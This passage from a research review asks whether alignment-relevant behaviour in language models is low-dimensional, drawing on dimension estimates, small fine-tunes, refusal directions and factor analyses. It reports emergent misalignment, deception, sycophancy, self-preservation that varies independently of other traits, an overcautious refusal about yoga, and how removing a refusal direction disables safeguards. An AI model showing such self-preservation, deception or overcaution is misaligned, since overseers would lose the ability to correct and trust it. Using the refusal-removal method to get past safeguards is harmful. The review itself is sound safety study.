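This criticism doesn't undermine the evidence for the peak in the middle layers, which Osman and colleagues found in both regimes. They also saw a sharp second peak near the end of the network in sets of passages at the switching point, and they attribute it to the switch. Nobody has established whether the late peaks in other studies have the same cause.

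### Why the true dimension cannot rise

Schulte and Rügamer raise a more basic objection, arguing that it is mathematically impossible for the estimates to rise in the early layers if they track intrinsic dimension.

Their argument uses the fact that a network layer can stretch distances only so much. A function f is Lipschitz if there is a fixed number L such that, for any two inputs x and y,

distance between f(x) and f(y) ≤ L × distance between x and y

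Multiplying by a matrix of weights is Lipschitz, and so are the other standard steps in a network, such as setting negative numbers to zero, normalising the activations and adding a layer's output to its input. A chain of Lipschitz functions is also Lipschitz, because the stretching factors multiply.

Now recall the pointwise dimension, which depends on how the probability p(r) of finding data within distance r of a point x changes as r shrinks. Let q(r) be the corresponding probability around f(x), after the layer has acted. Every point within r of x ends up within Lr of f(x), so the second region holds at least as much of the data:

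q(Lr) ≥ p(r)

Take logarithms and divide both sides by log(Lr). This is negative when r is small, so the inequality reverses:

log q(Lr) / log(Lr) ≤ log p(r) / (log r + log L)

As r approaches zero, log r falls without limit, so the fixed number log L becomes negligible by comparison. The left side becomes the dimension at f(x) and the right side the dimension at x, so the layer cannot raise the dimension. For example, it can fold or crumple a two-dimensional sheet, or squash it into a line, but it cannot make the sheet fill a three-dimensional solid.

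The true dimension therefore stays the same or falls from each layer to the next, but the estimates rise. A consistent bias cannot explain this, because estimates that were always half the true value would never rise either. Schulte and Rügamer conclude that the estimates do not indicate the true dimension even in relative terms.

The data might lie on several pieces with different dimensions, and pooling them might create a false rise in the estimates. The theorem still holds in this case, because pointwise dimension is local and the proof works on each piece separately. The Hausdorff dimension can't rise either. Schulte and Rügamer also estimated the dimension separately for each category of photograph in an image network, and the estimates still rose.

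Self-attention, the step in which a transformer combines information from different tokens, is an exception because it has no single stretching limit that covers all possible inputs. There is a limit on any bounded set of inputs, and the theorem applies there.

A larger gap is that the theorem covers the activations of all the tokens taken together, because each layer computes its output from all of them, whereas some estimates cover only the last token. The last token's activations can become more varied by drawing on the other tokens. For example, two prompts of equal length that end in "the" have identical activations at that position before the first layer, but different ones after it, because self-attention has mixed in the earlier words. A rise in last-token estimates is therefore compatible with the theorem. The contradiction is much clearer for image networks, where Ansuini and colleagues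 measured whole layers.

Schulte and Rügamer's second argument does cover the last token. A language model has a finite vocabulary, so its possible prompts form a possibly infinite list, and each prompt produces one point in a given layer. If a prompt occurs with probability c, the probability p(r) of falling within distance r of its point is at least c, however small r is. As r shrinks, log p(r) never falls below log c while log r falls without limit, so their ratio goes to zero. The true dimension of a language model's activations is therefore zero in every layer. The argument does not apply to images if one treats a digital photograph as an approximation to a continuous pattern of light.

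### What the curves might be measuring

Schulte and Rügamer gave 10,000 Wikipedia prompts to Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B to see what drives the estimates in language models. They recorded the last token in every layer and applied Gride at six scales, from the first and second neighbours to the 32nd and 64th. The estimates rose in the early layers of all three models.

The distances between points also rose. In the early layers, near and far neighbours moved away by similar amounts, which moves the ratio of their distances towards 1 and raises the estimate. For example, if every point has its first neighbour at distance 10 and its second at 12, TwoNN gives about 5.5. If the next layer adds 10 to both distances, making them 20 and 22, the estimate rises to about 10.5.

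Activations get longer through the network, and the distances between them grow in step. Schulte and Rügamer ruled out two possible causes of this spreading. The width of the layers is constant at 4,096, and the average angle between the activations of different prompts barely varies from layer to layer. Schulte and Rügamer suggest that the model has to add each prompt's particular context to the last token, which moves different prompts into different regions.

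The estimates also closely followed a measure called von Neumann entropy. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the total variance along each principal axis, the entropy is

S = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

Like the participation ratio, S measures how widely the variance is spread over straight directions. It equals log n when the variance is spread evenly over n axes. S can rise from layer to layer without contradicting any theorem, because a layer can bend a line so that it extends in more directions. Schulte and Rügamer propose interpreting the familiar curves as measurements of this spread.

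Entropy is probably part of the explanation, but the artificial data of Ansuini and colleagues suggests that it isn't all of it. Those points had the same variances and correlations as the real activations, and so the same entropy, yet TwoNN gave a far higher estimate for them than for the real activations. Distances between neighbours reflect curved structure that entropy doesn't measure.

### Are the estimates still useful?

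One reply to Schulte and Rügamer is that an estimate at a stated scale can be informative without the limit at zero distance. A newspaper photograph, for example, consists of separate dots of ink, but at arm's length it is a flat picture, and knowing that the dots have dimension zero would not help anyone describe it. Cheng and colleagues chose a range of neighbours over which their estimates were roughly constant, and doubling or halving the scale changed the values very little.

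*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, a 2023 paper on the Random Hierarchy Model, points to one way a finite sample can produce a false rise in estimated dimension. If one coordinate of a shape is stretched far more than the others, the estimate reflects only that coordinate. For example, if 1,000 points are scattered over a ribbon one kilometre long and one centimetre wide, neighbouring points are typically about a metre apart, so the width hardly affects their distances and the estimate is about 1. If a layer shrinks the length to one centimetre, the ribbon becomes a square and the estimate rises to 2, although the true dimension was 2 before the change as well. The higher estimate still reflects a real change, because the points are now close enough together to show variation across the width.

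The reply is therefore right that the estimates describe how activations are arranged. They change with training and with shuffled text in ways that make sense, and independently trained models give similar curves. The estimates also make it unlikely that activations fill a thousand dimensions evenly. By the rough calculation in the previous section, TwoNN would return about 200 for 5,000 points spread evenly through a thousand-dimensional ball, but it returns 10 to 40 for activation samples of similar size.

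But an estimate at a finite scale is not necessarily the number of coordinates needed to locate a point. The long ribbon can have an estimate of 1, even though locating a point on it also requires knowing how close the point is to each edge. Similarly, a network's activations could have a thousand dimensions and still give a low estimate if most of those dimensions varied only slightly, and the model's behaviour might depend on one of the dimensions the estimate missed.

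### What this means for oversight

Taken at face value, the estimates describe how varied the inputs are as a network encodes them, not how many ways the network's behaviour can go wrong. The hope that oversight will need little preference data rests on how behaviour differs between versions of a model that training might produce, but these studies hold the model fixed and change the text. Most of that text was ordinary prose or exam questions, so the model had little occasion to deceive anyone or resist being shut down.

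Two models can even have identical activations and opposite behaviour. For example, one model might answer yes or no when a user asks whether a plan is safe, while a second is identical except that the two words are swapped in its final step, which converts activations into a choice of token. The second model reverses every one-word answer, but the activations that lead to the answers are the same in both models, and so is every estimate of their dimension.

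A system with a low-dimensional input can also go wrong in many ways. A thermostat responds only to temperature, so its input has one dimension. If its maker can set the heating on or off separately for each of 50 one-degree steps, there are 50 independent choices to get right and 2⁵⁰ possible settings.

The number of regions where a model could err grows quickly with the number of dimensions. Dividing each of 20 dimensions into ten steps gives 10²⁰ regions, far too many for people to judge an example from each. An intrinsic dimension of 20 is low for a layer 4,096 wide, but a small amount of preference data would be enough for oversight only if the right behaviour followed a simple rule across those regions. Measuring activations alone cannot establish that it does.

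## How small a change can alter a model's behaviour?

A more direct test is to change the model itself and count how many numbers must be adjusted to change its behaviour. This measures dimension in the sense of control, and the count can be very small. On one set of mathematics problems, training 13 numbers brought a model with 7.6 billion parameters to within 5% of the accuracy it reached when all its parameters were trained.

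### Training in a random subspace

*Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Li, Farkhoor and colleagues, 2018) explains the idea with a toy problem. A list of 1,000 numbers must meet ten conditions. The first hundred must add up to 1, the second hundred to 2, and so on. From any solution, one can move in 990 independent directions without breaking a condition, so the set of solutions has 990 dimensions. The paper defines intrinsic dimension as the number of parameters minus the dimension of the set of solutions. Here it is 1,000 − 990 = 10, which equals the number of conditions.

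Nobody knows the full set of solutions for a neural network, so Li and colleagues look for a solution inside a random slice of the parameter space. Suppose the network has D parameters with starting values θ₀. They draw a random matrix P with D rows and d columns, freeze it, and write the parameters as

θ = θ₀ + Pz

where z is a list of d numbers that all start at zero. Training adjusts only z. Each change to z can move every parameter in the network, but only along the d directions set by the columns of P. They repeat the training with larger values of d until the network performs well.

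A straight wire stretched across a room shows why this works. A random line will almost certainly miss the wire, but a random plane will cross it if both extend far enough. The plane's two dimensions and the wire's one add up to the room's three. Likewise, in a D-dimensional space, a random d-dimensional slice meets a flat s-dimensional set of solutions once d + s reaches D, so the smallest d that works is D − s. Real solution sets are curved, so the slice might still miss.

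Trained networks are never perfect, so Li and colleagues recorded the d at which a network reached 90% of its normal performance. For a network with 199,210 parameters that reads handwritten digits, this was about 750. Across 20 networks of different sizes, the number of parameters varied by a factor of 24, but the 90% dimension varied by only a third, because the extra parameters mostly added more ways to reach the same result.

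The method can also give high numbers. When Li and colleagues shuffled the labels on 50,000 digits, so that a network could only memorise them, the dimension rose to 190,000. For a network that classifies ImageNet photographs, they could say only that the dimension was above 500,000, out of 1.2 million parameters. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) notes that the measured value also depends on the training algorithm and the loss one is willing to tolerate.

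*Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) applied the method to models already trained on a large body of text, using the pretrained weights as θ₀. RoBERTa-Large, which has hundreds of millions of parameters, needed 207 trained numbers to reach the 90% mark at judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, and 774 for a similar task with pairs of questions. BERT-Base, an older and smaller model, needed 1,608 and 8,030 for the same two tasks.

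The 90% threshold is lenient. If full training gives 85% accuracy, the target is only 76.5%. A model that always answers yes would come within about 10 points of that, because about two thirds of the sentence pairs mean the same thing.

Aghajanyan and colleagues trained a RoBERTa model from scratch and measured the intrinsic dimension of six tasks every 10,000 updates. The dimension kept falling, even though the pretraining did not include the tasks. It also tended to be lower for larger models.

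### Low-rank adapters

Random slices have largely given way to low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A network layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, W. LoRA leaves W frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + AB

The adapter's rank, r, is the number of columns in matrix A and the number of rows in matrix B. At rank one, the adapter measures how far the input points along one direction, then adds a proportional amount of another direction to the output. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, this means training 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million. A network has many such matrices, so a rank-one adapter for a whole model with 8 billion parameters still has about 3 million numbers.

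A rank-one adapter is often enough to change a model's behaviour. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) describes one for a 32-billion-parameter model, trained on worked solutions from a stronger model. It produced 73% to 90% of the improvement on reasoning tests that full training did. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025), a rank-one adapter did as well as higher-rank ones at making a 14-billion-parameter model safe without harming its reasoning.

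Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much lower with a method they call TinyLoRA:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from W and pick out the few directions that it already amplifies most. The P's are small random matrices that stay fixed. Training changes only the v's, and layers can share them, so the total number of trained parameters can be as low as one.

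Morris and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7.6 billion parameters on GSM8K, a collection of 7,500 mathematics word problems, rewarding it for each correct final answer. The model reached 91% accuracy with 13 trained parameters, which take up 26 bytes, and 95% with 120. The size of the improvement is unclear because they give the model's score before this training as 76% in one place and, from an earlier study, 88.2% in another.

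The gain is easier to see on harder problems. Across six mathematics tests, the untrained model averaged 40.3%. Training 13 numbers raised this to 50.1%, training 196 raised it to 53.2%, and full training raised it to 55.2%. So training 13 numbers gave about two thirds of the improvement from full training, and training 196 gave 87%.

Reinforcement learning was essential. When trained on written GSM8K solutions instead, the model scored only 83% with 13 trained numbers and 84% with 120. Morris and colleagues suggest that a written solution contains a lot of information, most of it irrelevant, and nothing marks which parts matter. A reward for a right or wrong answer carries at most one bit of information, but that bit indicates whether the model succeeded.

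They also suggest that 13 numbers could be enough because the model may already have the knowledge it needs, so training only has to change its style, for instance by making its answers longer. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models, perhaps because Qwen had seen similar problems in pretraining. All of these results are about mathematics and may not apply to honesty.

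### Directions for traits

Evidence on traits comes mostly from directions in a model's activations. Lambert describes persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. The method starts from a plain-language description of a trait. It averages the model's activations over answers that show the trait, then subtracts the average over answers that don't. Adding the resulting vector to the activations strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. Developers can also monitor a model by measuring how far its activations point along the vector. Researchers later extracted ten vectors, two for each of the "Big Five" personality traits, and found that they could combine them by simple arithmetic.

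Emergent misalignment also seems to need only a small change to the model. In 2025 Turner and colleagues produced it with a single rank-one adapter, and Soligo and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on different bad data ended up with similar misalignment directions. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeated the rank-one experiment on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, using risky financial advice, and also produced misalignment. But they could not consistently match the misalignment to the sudden turn in the adapter's direction that Turner and colleagues had reported.

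Rao and colleagues also tried to undo the damage with good financial advice. At first, 40 examples seemed to be enough, but the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared.

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) tested whether the structure exists before any bad training. Nadaf had the same Qwen model read identical answers twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful. Any difference in the activations therefore had to come from the description of the speaker. In each of four unrelated fields, Nadaf kept the four main directions in which the activations differed. The resulting four-dimensional subspaces from different fields overlapped by 0.51 on average, on a scale from 0 for no overlap to 1 for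 identical. Random subspaces of that size would overlap by less than 0.001.

Fine-tuning normally made 27.7% of answers misaligned, but none were misaligned when Nadaf blocked the subspace throughout training. Blocking a random subspace of the same size made no difference. Adding the subspace's directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, made up to 45.4% of answers misaligned. Nadaf also found that a fixed amount of bad data did more damage when it was spread over four fields, as one would expect if each field gave the model separate evidence about the same character.

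These results come from one model, and the block also stopped it from learning the narrow task. Nadaf tried three edits to the weights after training, but none removed the misaligned disposition. A few directions may be enough to bring out a trait but not to remove it.

### One direction or several?

Refusal is the best-studied case. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) examined 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found in each a single direction that was both necessary and sufficient for refusal. Removing it made the models answer many harmful requests that they would normally have declined, while adding more of it made them decline harmless ones. One model refused to list the health benefits of yoga, saying the information could be dangerous.

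Finding one direction that controls refusal does not rule out other directions that also control it, just as a house's main switch can turn off every light even though each room has its own switch.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for other directions that control refusal. In every model they tested, they found cones of up to five dimensions, meaning sets of perpendicular directions that could be mixed in any positive proportions and still control refusal. Perpendicular directions can affect each other in later layers, so they also applied a stricter test and found several directions that passed it. In this test, removing one direction must not change how strongly the activations express the other.

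*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal in three models, from declining to write hate speech to saying that a question is too vague. Each kind had its own direction in the models' activations, typically at an angle of 53 to 66 degrees to the others. Yet strengthening any one of them made the models refuse nearly everything, harmful or not. The choice of direction mainly changed the wording of the refusals, such as whether the models cited the law or said that an AI has no body.

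When Joad and colleagues removed the direction for safety refusals, however, the models still declined 30% to 50% of requests that were unclear or beyond their abilities. Refusal therefore looks one-dimensional when researchers increase it but many-dimensional when they try to remove it. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports two refusal directions about 75 degrees apart in a Gemma model, and warns that testing only one kind of refusal can make safety training look better than it is. Preference comparisons that cover only one kind could mislead developers in the same way.

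### Low rank in the outputs

All of these directions are inside the network, but Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) looked for structure in the model's outputs in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*. Before a language model outputs a token, it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Golowich and colleagues arranged these scores in large tables, with prompts along one side and possible responses along the other.

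The tables had low approximate rank in a wide range of models. If a table has rank k, every row is a weighted sum of the same k rows, so the scores for a new prompt can be built from the scores for old ones. Golowich and colleagues used this to generate a response to one prompt by combining a model's outputs on unrelated prompts, some of them nonsense. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) formally defines this property and notes that a model whose tables are exactly low rank is essentially equivalent to a much simpler kind of network.

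Low rank means that a model's responses to different prompts are strongly linked, which is encouraging for anyone who can check only some of them. But the table of responses is only approximately low-rank. A low-rank approximation of a table with a million rows can be very accurate on average and still be badly wrong in the one row where the model does something dangerous. Like the dimension estimates for activations, the finding describes a fixed model and doesn't cover how training could change it.

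### From few parameters to few examples

There is a mathematical reason to expect small updates to need less data. Suppose training adjusts d parameters and each is stored in b bits. There are then at most 2^(db) models that training could produce. Test one of them on n examples drawn independently from the situations of interest. If the model was chosen in advance, the chance that its true error rate exceeds its error rate on the sample by more than ε is at most

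exp(−2nε²)

This is Hoeffding's inequality. Training picks a model after seeing the examples, so the guarantee has to hold for all the candidates at once. The chance that any of them breaks it is at most the sum of the individual chances:

2^(db) × exp(−2nε²)

Set this equal to a small probability δ and solve for ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between true error and sample error is at most

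√[ (db ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ]

If the examples are comparisons, the error rate is the share of human choices that a reward model predicts wrongly. The table shows how many examples are enough to guarantee a small gap with 95% probability when each parameter takes 16 bits.

| Trained parameters | Gap of at most 10 points | Gap of at most 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 7,400 | 29,400 |
| 200 | 111,000 | 444,000 |
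| 7.6 billion | 4.2 trillion | 17 trillion |

For 13 parameters and the 7,500 problems in GSM8K, the guaranteed gap is just under 10 points, which is useful for such a large model. For 200 parameters and the roughly 3,700 sentence pairs that Aghajanyan and colleagues used, it is 55 points, which is too large to be useful. Their model did well on new pairs anyway. The formula gives a number of examples that is always enough, but far fewer can be enough in practice.

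The guarantee holds only if the subspace is fixed before anyone looks at the data. Random slices meet this condition, and so does TinyLoRA, because its directions come from the pretrained weights and a random draw. A direction that researchers find by studying the same examples does not meet it. Suppose they train one number along a direction in a layer 4,096 wide. If they fixed the direction beforehand, about 700 examples guarantee a gap of 10 points. If they used the data to choose it, the formula must count every direction they might have chosen, and it gives about 2.3 million examples. The pretrained weights must also be independent of the examples, which may not be true if Qwen had already seen similar mathematics problems.

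Even when the condition holds, finding a small update can take a lot of data. Morris and colleagues trained their model on the 7,500 GSM8K problems three times over, with four attempts at each problem per pass. That came to about 90,000 graded answers to set 13 numbers, which hold 208 bits in total. Some of this data was probably unnecessary, since they cite a case in which reinforcement learning worked with a single problem. But the amount of data matters for oversight because human judgement costs more than automatic marking.

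The formula also limits only the gap between sample error and true error. An untrained network with 13 adjustable numbers has the same guarantee, but it would get nearly every problem wrong, both in the sample and outside it. The Qwen result is impressive because so small a change was enough to produce a good model.

### A direction for "elephant"

The main objection to treating trait directions as evidence that values are simple is that a direction is useful only once the concept has been learned. A language model probably has one direction, or a handful, for the concept "elephant", but that doesn't mean you could explain elephants to an alien with a single 16-bit number. The number would help only someone who already knew what elephants are. On this view, the number of dimensions a model uses to represent goodness likewise has no bearing on how much data it takes to learn about goodness.

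The objection is right about description length. If a model had to learn what goodness is from scratch through comparisons, we could not expect the task to be short just because the direction is one-dimensional. A model with 8 billion parameters at 8 bits each holds 64 billion bits. Its notion of goodness can take up only part of that, but even a small fraction would be far too much to convey through human choices that carry at most one bit each.

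Comparisons don't have to supply the description, because a pretrained model already contains it. Unlike the alien, the model has been trained on a vast amount of writing about elephants and about right and wrong, so developers only have to indicate which of the things it has learned they mean. Two findings support this. Aghajanyan and colleagues found that the number of trained parameters a task needed fell as pretraining went on, and in Nadaf's experiment the distinction between reckless and careful speakers was present before any bad training.

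If a model already contains a description of the behaviour people want, picking it out can take very few comparisons. Suppose the model has a million candidate notions of good behaviour, and one of them is what people want. If each comparison is error-free and rules out half of the remaining candidates, twenty comparisons are enough to find it, because 2²⁰ is just over a million.

That proviso is the weakest part of the reply. "Honest" and "seems honest to the judge" are different notions, but they rank the same answer higher in nearly every comparison that a person can judge correctly, so a thousand such comparisons would not separate them. It may also be that none of the million notions is quite right, since a model learns them from what people have written, not from what people would want of an AI. Nadaf's subspace shows that a model can distinguish a reckless speaker from a careful one,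 but nobody has shown that its notion of a careful speaker matches the conduct people would want from a system more capable than they are.

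## Do the behaviours that matter for alignment vary together?

The behaviours that matter for alignment largely vary together. In the two studies that test this most directly, a single component accounts for 60% and 78% of the variation in behaviour scores. But attitudes to being shut down seem to vary independently, and deception partly does too in some tests.

The evidence comes from tables of scores, with one column for each test. Depending on the study, the rows are finished models, fine-tuned copies of a few models, or models that researchers have pushed towards one trait at a time.

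### Finished models

Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, tested 24 models from nine developers, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.2. They assembled 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, and each scenario gives the model some reason to misbehave. In one, a user wants help polishing the financial projections of a subscription business that loses $90 on every customer. If the model objects, the user points out that WeWork and Uber lost money for years, then mentions having raised $2 million for an earlier company. The model passes if it keeps objecting. Claude Opus 4.5 graded the answers from 1 to 5, and its grades correlated at 0.84 with people's average grades on a sample of 50.

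Models that did well on one behaviour tended to do well on the others. The correlations between pairs of behaviours averaged 0.54, and 95.3% of them were positive. The first principal component accounted for 60.2% of the variance and the second for 7.8%. Parallel analysis, which compares each component with what random data would produce, kept only the first. Strategic deception had a loading of 0.963 on that component, which therefore accounts for 93% of the variance between models on that test.

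Self-preservation was the only behaviour with a negative loading, at −0.113. Petrova and Burden conclude that models with better general scores are less self-preserving, but their scoring implies the reverse. In their example, a model gets full marks for wanting its developers to keep a kill switch rather than remove it. A negative loading would then mean that better-behaved models were slightly less willing to accept shutdown. But with 24 models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.4 to be distinguishable from chance, so the safest conclusion is that self-preservation and the general score are unrelated.

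The general factor might just be capability, since a more capable model may be better at spotting what a scenario is testing. Petrova and Burden compared the factor with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of ability, for 19 of the models. The correlation was 0.72, so capability accounts for about 52% of the variation in the factor. They take the remainder as a sign that the factor is more than capability. But with only 19 models, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.40 to 0.88, so the true share could be from 16% to 78%.

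Petrova and Burden checked only the factor as a whole. A more demanding check would remove capability from each of the 37 scores and then see whether a common factor remained. *Safetywashing* (2024) introduced a related test, which extracts the first component from a set of capability benchmarks and measures each safety benchmark's correlation with it separately.

They also acknowledge that the factor could reflect developers' effort. A company that works hard on honesty probably also works hard on privacy and manipulation. Closed models averaged 4.05 and open ones 3.41, and the three Mistral models scored lowest. If effort is the explanation, the scores rise together because companies work on all of these behaviours, and training a model to be honest would not necessarily make it less manipulative.

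*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found a much weaker relationship between safety tests. It compared 18 models on several existing benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks using software tools. The median correlation between benchmarks was 0.22. The first component accounted for 48.7% of the variance, but it had two measures of capability at one end and refusal to carry out harmful tasks at the other. When the analysis used ranks instead of raw scores, its share fell to 40.8% and parallel analysis kept no factors. Petrova and Burden used one format and one grader for all their tests, which may have made their scores more alike.

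The evidence for a single factor is stronger within one behaviour. For *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) collected 1.9 million responses to harmful requests in ten languages. The responses came from 61 configurations of 16 models, most of which were run at several randomness settings. The requests covered 18 kinds of harm, and models that refused one kind generally refused the others. The first factor was 7.37 times as large as the second, well above the ratio of 3 they required to treat the data as one-dimensional. On a second set of requests the ratio was 3.31, which they call borderline.

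Even here, a single score leaves out differences between languages that matter in practice. Grok models complied with 22.0% of harmful requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali, while GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese.

### Fine-tuned copies

Fine-tuning copies of the same model avoids the problem of developers' effort. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, producing 104 fine-tuned models. They tested these for eight behaviours: hallucination, sycophancy, deception, dangerous content, hostility to humans, abuse, discrimination, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They excluded questions on the subject of a model's training data, so a model trained on bad medical advice did not score as more misaligned for giving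 more of it.

Domingues and colleagues measured each change as a share of the room left for the behaviour to get worse. If r is the rate of bad answers before fine-tuning and r′ the rate after it,

shift = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A model that deceives in 60% of tests before fine-tuning and 80% afterwards has a shift of 0.5, because it has moved halfway from 60% to 100%. The average shift was 0.23. In control models, which mostly trained on the same prompts with good answers, the average was −0.02, so the bad answers caused the change.

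The eight shifts mostly moved together. The first component accounted for 77.5% of their variance, the second for 9.8% and the third for 4.1%. Domingues and colleagues report an effective dimension of 1.63, using the participation ratio, which is one divided by the sum of the squared shares of variance. The published shares are consistent with this figure. The first three contribute 0.612 to the sum and the other five add between 0.0015 and 0.0034, which gives an effective dimension of about 1.63. When Domingues and colleagues shuffled the data to break any link between behaviours, the effective dimension was 7.38 out of a possible 8.

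Deception dominated the second component, with a loading of 0.86, and CBRN dominated the third, with 0.83. Domingues and colleagues think these behaviours vary partly independently of the others. For example, Gemma-4-31B had a shift of 0.425 for deception but no more than 0.07 for any of the other seven behaviours, so its average shift of only 0.079 makes it look almost immune to emergent misalignment. The formula exaggerates the deception shift a little, because Gemma already deceived in 70% of the tests and its rate rose by only 12 points. But using plain differences in rates instead of shifts barely changed the effective dimension, which came to 1.67.

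Poor measurement may explain part of the separation. Domingues and colleagues used two AI judges, which agreed with a human grader less on deception and CBRN than on any other behaviour. Errors in a score weaken its correlation with other scores, so a badly graded behaviour can look independent when it is not.

A single misalignment rate also misses differences between fine-tunes that are too large to be noise from the choice of questions. Domingues and colleagues gave every fine-tune the eight questions featured in the original insecure-code study, and 1,317 pairs of fine-tunes had identical rates of misaligned answers. In 68% of those pairs, the two fine-tunes' shifts in at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.2. Deception differed most in 63% of these cases. Fine-tuning on insecure code led to an average misalignment rate of zero on the eight questions across these models, but it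 shifted discrimination by 0.18.

Schreiber and Goldstein found a similar split when they fine-tuned models on insecure code. Of about two dozen training runs, alignment scores fell significantly in 7 and truthfulness in 13, but only 5 runs showed both declines. About four would be expected to show both even if the declines were unrelated.

### What centring removes

The figure of 1.63 describes only how models differ when they train on the same data, because Domingues and colleagues first subtracted each dataset's average profile from the results of the eight models trained on it. This leaves out any tendency of one dataset to cause deception and another to cause abuse.

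An invented example shows how much subtracting the dataset averages can change a correlation. Suppose that in a sensitive model, dataset A raises deception by 0.4 and abuse by 0.1, while dataset B raises deception by 0.1 and abuse by 0.4. In a resistant model, each dataset has half these effects. Across the four fine-tunes, the correlation between deception and abuse is −0.57, because each dataset mainly raises one of them. After subtracting the dataset averages, the correlation is +0.47, because the sensitive model has more of both.

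The real models differed widely in sensitivity, with an average shift of 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Much of the first component may therefore reflect how strongly a model reacts to any kind of harmful fine-tuning. A developer deciding what data to collect also needs to know which behaviours each dataset changes, and centring removes much of that information.

### One trait at a time

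The most direct way to test whether two traits vary together is to change one and measure the other. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) did this for 24 traits, including cooperation, sycophancy, power-seeking and claiming to be sentient. They used four methods to change a trait: an instruction at the start of the conversation, eight worked examples in the prompt, fine-tuning on 50 example answers, and reinforcement learning with a reward for showing the trait. They tested Qwen3.5-9B and the pretrained model it came from, as well as a Nemotron model with 120 billion parameters, but could not use every method on every model.

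After each push, Hunter and colleagues measured all 24 traits. The change in an untargeted trait, called spillover, was typically about a quarter as large as the change in the targeted trait.

They then ran a factor analysis on 19 of the traits, treating every altered version of a model as a separate personality. This gave 73 to 89 versions per model. Three factors accounted for about half the variance:

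- narcissism, claims of superintelligence, appetite for risk, power-seeking and sycophancy
- agreeableness and care for the user, with punitiveness at the opposite end
- honesty and humility, cooperation, and rule-based ethics

All three factors appeared in all three models. Each model's factors matched those of the other two at 0.92 or more, on a scale where 1 means identical loadings, while matches in shuffled data rarely exceeded 0.58. Self-preservation did not belong to any of the factors, as its largest average loading was −0.07.

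Training on harmless traits still raised self-preservation more often than it raised any other worrying trait. Fine-tuning a model to claim sentience raised its self-preservation by 1.10 standard deviations of scores on individual questions, and training a model in rule-based ethics raised it by 0.57. A trait can therefore change a lot without varying with any of the main factors.

The same kind of fine-tuning showed that strengthening one good trait doesn't always strengthen others. Training for cooperation made models more willing to comply with harmful requests (+0.84), more punitive (+0.62) and less agreeable (−0.52). A few comparisons about pleasant behaviour may therefore not be enough to make a model behave well in other ways.

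Hunter and colleagues also found that spillover depends on the training method. Spillover from fine-tuning one model correlated at 0.71 with spillover from fine-tuning the other two on the same traits, but at only 0.42 with spillover from reinforcement learning on the same model. The fine-tuned models all learned from the same example answers, so some of their agreement may come from qualities of those answers other than the trained trait. But in reinforcement learning, each model learns from answers it writes itself, and spillover still correlated at 0.63 across models.

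If training simply selected a character, a trait should come with the same other traits however the model acquired it. Hunter and colleagues think the persona selection model is partly right, since the factors bear some resemblance to human personality, but that it does not explain the effect of the method. They ran each combination only once, so some of the differences could be due to random variation between runs.

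Two further results are hard to explain with a few shared factors. First, spillover often works in only one direction. Training for honesty and humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, but training for narcissism changed honesty and humility by only −0.08. Factor analysis cannot detect this, because the correlation between two traits has no direction.

Second, much of the spillover had little to do with the target trait. Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on almost anything made it more like its pretrained version. The spillover from training on a given trait had a correlation of 0.58 with the average effect of training on other traits. Hunter and colleagues subtracted each method's average effect before their factor analysis, so this drift is not one of the three factors.

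Experiments that alter a model's activations have found irregular side effects. *SteeringSafety* (2025) found that these depend on the combination of method, model and behaviour. Suppressing refusal usually made models more sycophantic but did not always make them more toxic. Reducing hallucination shifted different models' political views in opposite directions.

### What models report about themselves

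Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, found five factors in what models say about themselves: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. Each of the 25 models answered a questionnaire 30 times, with 300 items about habits such as refusing too readily or adding disclaimers. The factors were nearly identical in two halves of the data and remained when the analysis used only each model's average answers.

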